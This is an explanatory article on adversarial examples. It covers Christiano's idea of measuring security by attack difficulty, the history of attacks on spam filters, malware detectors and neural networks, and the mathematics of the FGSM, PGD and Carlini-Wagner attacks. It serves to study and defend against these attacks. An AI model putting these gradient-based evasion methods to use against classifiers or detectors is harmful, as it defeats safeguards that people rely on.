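# Adversarial Examples and the Idea of Measuring a Policy's Security by How Hard It Is to Attack

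## Measuring a policy's security by how hard it is to make it fail

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. In 2013, image-recognition researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. In October 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed measuring the security of any decision-making system by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. He included people as well as programs, since a human judge will also go badly wrong on some inputs.

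### Classifiers, gradients and small changes

Here, a policy is any rule or trained system that turns an input into an output or an action. A classifier is a simple policy that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier takes such a list and outputs a label, usually with a probability for each possible label.

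Developers train that function rather than writing it by hand. They start with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and score it on labelled examples with a loss, a number that is small when the output is right and large when it is wrong. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient until the average loss is low.

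The same calculation works on the picture. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which small changes to the image would raise the loss most. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, tests which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

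That push is a perturbation, a list of numbers added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm is the perturbation's overall length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 150,528 of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 on both norms. The spread-out change is therefore smaller by the L-infinity norm but larger by the L2 norm, so a claim that a model withstands "small" changes is meaningful only if it specifies the norm and the limit.

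A perturbation's norm also does not measure how much it changes an image's meaning. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), Ian Goodfellow showed three perturbations that all had an L2 norm of 3.96. One changed what the image showed, one was random and left the class unchanged, and one turned the image into something that belonged to no class.

How hard an attack is also depends on the attacker, so any measurement of it has to state what resources the attacker may use. Security engineers begin with a threat model, which Papernot and Goodfellow (2016), in *Breaking things is easy*, define as a formal set of assumptions about an attacker's capabilities and goals. They observe that most machine learning until then had assumed no opponent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's knowledge to these assumptions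 and shows how much they vary between applications. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. A norm limit makes little sense there, because the malware's author can rewrite as much of the program as they like provided that it still does its damage.

Attackers are mainly divided by what they know into white-box attackers, who have full access to the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients, and black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. A black-box attacker may see a probability for every label or only the top label, and may have a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow the defender to keep a small secret,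 such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

### What Christiano proposed

By Christiano's definition, a policy A is more secure the harder it is for anyone to find an input that makes it behave badly. An alternative measure is the failure rate, the probability that A behaves badly on an input drawn at random from some stated distribution. The failure rate is the natural choice in machine learning, where most work has traditionally assumed that training and test examples all come independently from the same distribution, as Goodfellow notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Christiano considered the failure rate but thought difficulty was more meaningful. He reasoned that if finding a bad input is exponentially difficult, nobody will run into one in practice.

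His worries about bad inputs help explain the preference. Human judgement fails on some inputs because they trick or threaten the person, trigger a bug in the interface that collects the judgement, or are simply strange. A machine that optimises hard for human approval will tend to find those inputs, and a machine that learns by imitating people will inherit the same weaknesses. An effective search is enough to find them, even without malice. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to what such a search will find, because the search does not draw from the ordinary distribution.

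In a discussion of the idea, Christiano gave a more mathematical version, in which the policy should do acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is sufficiently easy to sample from. This condition covers all such distributions, including those an attacker designs to make the policy fail, whereas a failure rate is measured on one distribution fixed in advance.

Christiano attached two caveats to the definition. The first is that "behaves badly" is hard to define. A classifier's outputs can be checked against correct answers, but there may be no such answers for a system that gives advice or takes actions. Christiano offered only the intuition that the policy fails to do even roughly what people want, and he expected real uses to need a definition specific to the domain. The second is that difficulty can be measured in gradient steps, queries, computation, hours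 of expert time or money. A policy that is hard to attack by one of these measures may be easy to attack by another, so "more secure" is ambiguous. Christiano wanted to make policies progressively harder to attack, and for that he thought it enough to show that some notion of difficulty goes up significantly. This is a weak requirement, because a change that multiplies the number of queries a black-box attacker needs may do nothing against someone who has the parameters.

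How hard a system is to attack also depends on who is attacking it. Christiano said he would be happy with a system that withstood attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing resources. He did not ask for security against every conceivable attacker, since a powerful enough one can break into the building. Wei Dai doubted that this made the problem any easier. He argued that nobody knows how to write "no smarter than" into a security proof, and that the other route to security, finding the holes before the attacker does, fails once the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defender. This seems right as an objection to the hope of reaching Christiano's standard. It is a weaker objection to the measure itself, because one can still record how hard an attack is for the attackers one actually faces, as long as one does not assume it would be as hard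 for a better attacker.

### One bad input in a trillion

Policies with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how hard they are to make fail. In an invented example, each input is a string of 40 bits, so there are 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. Three attackers each face a policy that behaves badly on exactly one string and properly on all the rest. If inputs arrive uniformly at random, all three policies have the same failure rate, about 9 in 10 trillion.

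The policy's output on a harmless string gives the first attacker no hint of where the bad one is, so the attacker can only try one string after another. This takes about 2^39 (550 billion) tries on average, which is a little over six days at a million tries a second, or more than 17,000 years at one try a second.

The next attacker faces a leaky policy, which returns each output along with a count of how many of the 40 bits match the bad string. The attacker submits any string, such as all zeros, and notes the count. They then flip the first bit and submit the string again, keeping the flip if the count rises and undoing it if the count falls. Once they have done the same for the other 39 bits, every bit is right, and the bad string is among those they have already submitted. This takes 41 queries, one for the starting string and one for each bit.

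The last attacker is a saboteur, who planted the failure by tampering with the training and needs a single query.

Like a gradient in a real attack, the count in the leaky policy shows the attacker after each step whether the step went the right way. The saboteur's advantage is knowledge they had at the start. The sabotaged policy itself may be identical to the silent one, string for string. How hard a policy is to attack is therefore undefined until someone specifies the threat model. For any policy with a bad input, there is a trivial program that prints that input, and the only difficulty is obtaining that program.

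If a share p of random inputs make a policy fail, an attacker who can draw such inputs and recognise a failure will find one after about 1/p draws on average. A high failure rate therefore rules out high security, and Christiano accordingly expected his method of improving security not to work on any policy that already fails on random inputs with significant probability. But a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that a policy is hard to attack, as the 41 queries show.

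Without the count, an attacker needs 550 billion queries to break the leaky policy instead of 41, although the policy still fails on exactly the same string. OpenAI discuss the equivalent change to an image classifier, where the model outputs only the most likely label and withholds the probabilities. They deny that this makes the model more robust, because it gives the attacker fewer clues but the model still fails on the same inputs. By Christiano's measure, however, hiding this information does add robustness for as long as it hinders attackers. With image classifiers it often doesn't, because attackers can train their own model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original.

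### The link to research on adversarial examples

Christiano's definition reads like a generalisation of adversarial-example research, but the 2016 text that contains it does not cite that research. The two are connected through the people involved and through later work. Christiano argued in a separate piece that controlling AI systems and securing them are basically the same problem, and wrote that he had absorbed much of this view from "Ian at OpenAI". He gave no surname, but he almost certainly meant Ian Goodfellow, who researched adversarial examples and whose lecture slides of 5 October 2016 describe him as a research scientist at OpenAI. Christiano credited him with the general approach of treating control as a security problem, not with the definition.

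In February 2018, Christiano wrote about how to stop machine-learning systems from failing catastrophically even in the worst case. He listed three approaches. One was adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs that an attack has found to make it fail, and he cited two papers as examples, both co-written by Goodfellow. Another was to prove that no such input exists, for which he cited work on certified defences against adversarial examples.

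Researchers studying adversarial examples were also connecting their work to AI safety. In a piece with Goodfellow as first author, OpenAI called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. Later in 2017, Goodfellow gave a talk titled *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* at a workshop on aligned artificial intelligence.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Christiano, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which defenders submit a classifier that must tell birds from bicycles and attackers try to fool it with any image they like, with no norm limit. Brown and Olsson explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) that an attacker could photograph a real bird, render one in 3D software or paste together a composite. The image had to show clearly one or the other,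 so a bird riding a bicycle was not allowed. If a change to an existing image is tiny, one can assume that the right label stays the same, but a new image has no label, so the organisers used a panel of human judges. An attack succeeds if the judges agree unanimously on what the image shows and the classifier confidently outputs the other label. The classifier may abstain on any of the attackers' images, but it must reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean ones, so that it cannot win by abstaining on everything.

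This is close to Christiano's definition, with "behaves badly" made precise for one small domain. But Brown and colleagues stated a stricter aim. They wanted classifiers that are never confidently wrong, not just ones whose errors are hard to discover, so they required every defence to be open to full white-box inspection. Their proposed test, however, was for a defence to survive 90 days of attack with prize money on offer. Surviving would show that confident mistakes were hard for those attackers to find, but not that there were none.

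Most of the adversarial-example literature keeps the limit on size, and its standard measures differ from Christiano's in another way. Carlini and colleagues give two. One fixes a limit ε on the perturbation, takes for each test input x with correct label y the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, and averages:

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the model, L the loss, x′ the altered input and D the distance between the two inputs, for instance by the L2 norm. The alternative is to find the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example and average those distances. The formula measures damage and the alternative measures distance, but neither measures the work of finding a bad input. A bad input can be very close to a harmless one and still take a very long time to find. For example, the bad string in the silent policy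 differs by only one bit from each of forty harmless strings.

Researchers usually can't compute the exact maximum for a large network, so they run an attack for as long as is practical and report the worst input it found. A published robustness figure therefore depends partly on how much effort went into the attack.

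## The finding that tiny changes flip a network's answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that, for every network studied and each image tried, a standard optimisation routine found a change that was very hard to see and made the network give a wrong label. This contradicted the assumption that a network that recognises a picture will also recognise a nearly identical one, which had seemed safe as neural networks began to match people on some standard tests. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers cared about contrived ones.

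*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, explains that the group wanted to see which features of an image a network relied on, and had not set out to attack anything. They looked for the smallest change that would move an image from one class to another, and expected it to alter the background or the object's shape.

### Searching for the smallest change

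Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f a classifier. The experimenter picks a wrong label l and looks for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The range condition ensures that the result is still a valid image. Solving the problem exactly is hard, partly because f outputs only a label, and a label gives no sign of getting closer to l until it flips. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss, which changes smoothly:

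minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability, so minimizing the formula balances keeping the change small against moving the network towards the wrong label, and c sets how much weight the size of the change gets. The researchers ran L-BFGS for different values of c. This routine uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves, which helps it choose better steps than it would from the latest gradient alone. In this formula a larger c gives a smaller change, so the useful value is the largest c that still flips the label to l, although the paper describes a search for the minimum c.

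If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips, this procedure would find the smallest change exactly. But a neural network's loss has many dips, and the procedure can settle in one that isn't the deepest. The distortion it finds is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest bad input, and a smaller change might also flip the network's answer.

### How small the changes were

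Szegedy and colleagues measured the distortion between the original image x and the altered image x′ as

√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where n is the number of pixel values. This is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of n, which makes images of different sizes comparable. If every value moves by 0.01, the distortion is 0.01 however large the image.

On AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. That is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files usually use for each colour value. The paper shows a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches.

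The group took most of its measurements on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Two small networks, with two layers of 100 or 200 units, classified all their training images correctly and misclassified about 1.6% of new ones. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly five times as large, caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. The group suggested that the inputs that fool the networks lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits.

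### Failures that networks share

Training starts from random parameter values, so two networks trained for the same task end up with different parameters. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect the exact changes that fool a network to depend on the random details of its training too. To test this, they built adversarial examples for each of several models and ran them through the others.

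The table below gives the percentage of MNIST training images that each model got wrong. The linear models add up weighted pixel values for each digit. Their "penalty" is weight decay, a term added to the training loss to discourage large weights. The autoencoder model puts a classifier on top of a network that has learned to reproduce its input. The table omits a third linear model, with a medium penalty.

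| Images shown to the models | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Built for linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Built for linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Built for 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
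| Built for 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Built for autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples also fool other models, but the fraction varies a great deal. The strongly penalised linear model got 21% to 25% of the other models' examples wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so almost nothing transferred to it. The results for the two networks are better evidence of transfer. Examples built for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, four times the rate for much larger random noise. Examples built for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. The examples that transferred best, those built for the strongly penalised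 linear model, were also the most distorted. The size of the distortion can't fully explain the transfer, though, because random noise twice as large had little effect on the networks.

All these models had learned from the same images, which might have explained the shared failures. The researchers therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks on one half and a third, with the same layout as one of the first two, on the other. This time they altered test images that none of the networks had seen. Images altered to fool one of the two networks with the same layout also fooled the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. This effect was small, but when the researchers enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This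 makes sense if the two networks draw similar boundaries between digits in slightly different places, since the smallest change that fools one network stops just past that network's boundary and may need to be larger to cross the other's.

The researchers were most surprised that adversarial examples transferred between networks with different training data. If a network fails because of quirks in its training images, a network that never saw those images should not fail in the same way. They took the transfer as a sign that overfitting to one training set could not be the whole cause. They could not explain why the networks shared these failures, which a later account attributed to their near-linear behaviour.

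### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers and the people who studied them already knew that carefully chosen changes could fool a spam filter when random ones failed. A naive Bayes filter, then a common kind, scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), John Graham-Cumming recalled showing in 2004 that adding random words to spam made such a filter more accurate. Adding words typical of legitimate mail, however, got spam through.

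In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this contest as a game in which every change to a message costs the spammer something. They showed how to compute the "minimum cost camouflage", the cheapest set of changes that gets a given message past the filter. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than the delivered message is worth. Szegedy and colleagues later posed the same problem for images, with a different definition of cost.

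Naive Bayes filters are linear, and some researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist such tricks. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 paper in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM, a type of classifier that predates deep networks). The most aggressive attack they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think the attack did so poorly because it was suited to linear classifiers.

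Šrndić and Laskov then joined the team that built a better attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used the detector's internal score g, which is positive for files it calls malicious and negative for files it calls legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, their attack follows the gradient to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

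where d is a distance and d_max is the attacker's budget. The detectors counted keywords in the structure of each PDF. Removing objects from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, and d_max was the number they could add. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. A nonlinear SVM held out longer.

The attack at first stalled after a few steps against neural networks, which made them seem much more robust. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the search no direction. The attack did much better once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones. They also simulated an attacker who could not see inside the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labelled with the detector's verdicts. Files prepared on the substitute evaded the real detector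 almost as often as those prepared with full access to it.

Biggio's group published its paper a few months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs on 21 December 2013, and people have disputed who discovered adversarial examples since. Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly to correct what they call a misconception, that the field began in 2014 with deep networks. Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, calls the two discoveries concurrent. He accepts that Biggio's group published first, but says his own earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. Biggio and Roli also call it a parallel discovery, from different starting points, so the two sides agree on most of the history.

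They disagree more over who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli cite their own group's experiment with substitute classifiers. That experiment came earlier, but its substitute was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on the target's answers. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between different types of model, and between networks that shared no training images. Biggio and Roli claim too much when they say the 2013 paper also contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against a nonlinear classifier. Its demonstration on digits, which turned a 3 into a 7, attacked a linear SVM, and its nonlinear results were for PDF files.

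Szegedy's group deserves credit for discovering that deep image classifiers fail under changes people can barely see, and for the name "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write the paper. For years, many people who built on their work did not know the older research. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group, suggests trying the search on an SVM, which Biggio's group had done the year before. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, complain that later papers on deep networks overlooked the earlier field and with it the importance of threat models. When ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made Szegedy's paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, the citation said the idea had "helped spawn" the study of adversarial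 attacks. That is true for deep learning, but spam researchers had begun studying such attacks almost ten years earlier.

### Smallest distortion as a score

The average smallest distortion scored how hard a network is to fool, and was apparently the first such score for deep networks. Spam filters already had one by 2005, when *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) defined a classifier's "minimal adversarial cost". In its tests, a simulated spammer needed a median of 23 word changes to get past one filter and 10 to get past another.

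The linear models on MNIST show why such a score should be reported with the error rate on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues trained one of them with an extremely strong weight penalty and could still fool it, but this took an average distortion of 0.14, more than double the 0.062 that fooled the weakly penalised model. By this score it was the most robust model in the experiment. But it misclassified 20% of ordinary test images, compared with 7.4% for the weakly penalised model and 1.54% for the 200-unit network. Small weights make the output respond weakly to any change in the pixels, including the changes that distinguish one digit from another. In the extreme case, a classifier that always answers "3" is useless even though no change to the image can alter its answer.

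Averaging also loses information. Two networks can have the same average distortion if fooling one takes a moderate change on every image, while fooling the other takes a huge change on half of them and almost none on the rest. Biggio and Roli prefer a curve that shows how often attacks succeed at each size of change. A complete list of smallest distortions would contain the same information, since an attacker limited to a given size of change can fool the network on exactly those images whose smallest distortion is within that limit. Biggio and Roli also object that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and would instead use the full limit to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, which also makes the example more likely to fool other models.

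Szegedy and colleagues did not use the score to test a defence. They trained a small network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. That error was measured on ordinary images, and the paper does not report whether the network became harder to fool.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also takes a first step towards a lower limit on the smallest distortion, a distance within which no bad input can exist. For each layer of AlexNet, it calculates an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. If these bounds were small, a tiny change to the image could not change the label. They range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together over eight layers they allow a magnification of almost 800,000. The paper notes that bounds this large do not prove that bad inputs exist, but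 they also rule out almost nothing. The only informative limit on the smallest distortion for AlexNet was therefore the upper one, the 0.0065 that the search had found.

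## Attacks that follow the gradient

The L-BFGS search found very small changes, but solving an optimisation problem for every image made it too slow to run throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a formula that needs only one gradient. They derived the formula from an explanation of why networks have this weakness, which starts with linear classifiers.

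### A thousand changes of 0.005

Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 input values, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is zero or more and "no" otherwise. For one input, the total is −0.5, so the classifier outputs "no" with a margin of 0.5.

An attacker now raises each value by 0.005 where its weight is 0.1 and lowers it by 0.005 where its weight is −0.1. Each change adds 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 to the total. A thousand of them add 0.5, which brings the total to zero and flips the answer to "yes". Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. In an image file, 0.005 is little more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

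In general, if an input has n values, the weights have average size m, and each value can change by up to ε, the attacker can move the total by up to εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this product grows with n, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With the same weights and margin but only 10 input values, the attacker would have to change each one by 0.5, half its range.

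### The fast gradient sign method

In a linear classifier the gradient of the total with respect to the input is simply the list of weights, so the attacker in the example was following the sign of the gradient. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers choose components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss L as if it were linear around the image x and makes the best move for that case:

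x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" turns each entry into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability, the formula gives the most damaging change within the limit. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s in the MNIST digits, from 1.6% to 99%. With the same limit, a neural network that had learned all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs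 in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. GoogLeNet, a network that classifies larger photographs, changed its label for one picture at ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an image file can record.

### Is linearity to blame?

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. If so, bad inputs should fill broad regions of the space of images, rather than the small scattered pockets that Szegedy's group had imagined, because any direction that roughly agrees with the gradient will produce one if the step is long enough. To test this, Goodfellow's group moved a picture of a 4 along the direction of the attack and recorded the network's logits, the scores it gives each label before converting them into probabilities. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range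 of step sizes ε.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) provided independent support in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They took 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and moved step by step from each original to an adversarial version. The logit of the wrong label rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

The linear account could also explain transfer, which had puzzled Szegedy's group. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues ran examples built for one network through a shallow linear model and through a radial basis function network, which responds only near certain points and is much less linear. When the original network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the original network and the radial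 basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow's group concluded that linearity explains a significant share of transfer but not all of it.

The main objection is that the margin in the worked example stays at 0.5 whether there are 10 inputs or 1,000. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that if pixels and weights keep the same typical values, the total also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker gains nothing from extra dimensions. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

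They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black to white, which would change a person's answer too.

Tanay and Griffin are right about enlarged images, where neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. Those pixels shift the total in the same direction, so the margin grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. The attacker's changes also add up in proportion to n, so the change needed per pixel stays about the same. But if the pixels' contributions are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, the total typically grows only with the square root of n, and the change needed per pixel shrinks as n grows.

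Networks with random weights behave in this second way. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs of d numbers with an L2 norm of √d. It proves that the network's output and its gradient both typically have a size of around 1, and that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One gradient step with a length of around 1 therefore flips the sign of the output with high probability. That step is only about 1/√d as long as the input, which for a photograph of 150,528 numbers would be about 1/400. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to random networks with more layers. It also distinguishes why bad inputs are everywhere from why an attacker can find them with one gradient, which matters for measuring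 security. Earlier geometric arguments explained only the first, by showing that in many dimensions nearly every point is close to a boundary between classes.

Trained networks are not random, however, and Tanay and Griffin suggested that a trained classifier's fragility depends mainly on the angle of its boundary; linearity doesn't determine it. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate them well and still pass very close to all of them if it tilts far enough in directions in which real images hardly vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrated this by gradually tilting a linear classifier of 3s and 7s. Its performance on ordinary digits stayed the same, but smaller and smaller changes were enough to fool it.

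A textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, calls high dimension only "a potential cause" and gives conditions under which a gradient step must succeed against a ReLU network, which is made of linear pieces. If Φ(x) is the network's output, positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary appears to lie at a distance of

|Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖₂

The step works if this distance is shorter than both the distance to the nearest image that truly belongs to another class and the distance to the edge of the linear piece. In the worked example it is 0.5 / (0.1 × √1000), or about 0.16. A network is therefore fragile when its margin is small compared with its gradient. Serban and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no explanation of adversarial examples had won general acceptance. The linear account has held up best in explaining why a single gradient so often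 leads to a failure, but it is much weaker at predicting which classifiers will fail or how small a change will be enough.

### Taking many steps

The gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only while the loss stays close to a straight line. In their paper *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) divided the attack into small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

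xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The clip function limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps its value within the valid range. On the 0-to-255 scale, the experiments used a step size of α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With one gradient per step, an attack with ε = 16 computes 20 gradients.

They tested both methods on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet images. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest limit they tried. Raising the limit hardly made this attack more effective until ε passed 32, when the changes were also starting to make the images hard for people to recognise. At limits below 48, the iterated attack fooled the network more often than the one-step attack and left the content of the images intact.

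A search that always starts from the original image can still get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore started from a random point within the limit, took the same kind of steps, and repeated this from other random points. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, with random restarts. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which for other norms becomes a move to the nearest permitted point. Their longest attack used 20 starts of 100 steps each, or 2,000 gradients per image.

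Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see how much a single run might miss. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no extreme values. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with significantly higher loss. This made PGD attractive as a standard test, although they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist that gradient-based attacks would not find. The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of the linear account, because some of PGD's perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

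### Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change

PGD looks for the most damaging input within a given limit. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner had returned to Szegedy's problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. They wanted an attack strong enough to test a defence that had stopped all the existing ones. In its L2 version, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

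g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where δ is the perturbation and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i. The function g, a margin loss, measures how far label t trails the leading label. With κ = 0, the attackers' usual setting, g falls to zero once t has caught up, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. A larger κ makes the search continue until the wrong answer is confident.

Szegedy and colleagues used the network's ordinary training loss to steer the search towards the wrong label, with a constant c weighting that loss against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner found that the loss's gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later, when the loss would outweigh the size of the change. Logits change much more evenly, so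 one value of c can work throughout. On MNIST, with wrong labels chosen at random, using a margin loss on the logits instead reduced the average L2 distortion from 4.35 to 3.47.

In this formula c multiplies the margin loss, so a smaller c puts more weight on keeping the change small, and the attacker wants the smallest c that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner looked for it with 20 rounds of binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. To keep pixels valid without clipping, they wrote each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimized w rather than the pixel values.

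Each round took 10,000 gradient steps, so the full search requires 200,000 gradients for one image and one wrong label, before any restarts. Even so, none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image. But in 92% of cases, the search was already within about 5% of its best result after 1,000 steps.

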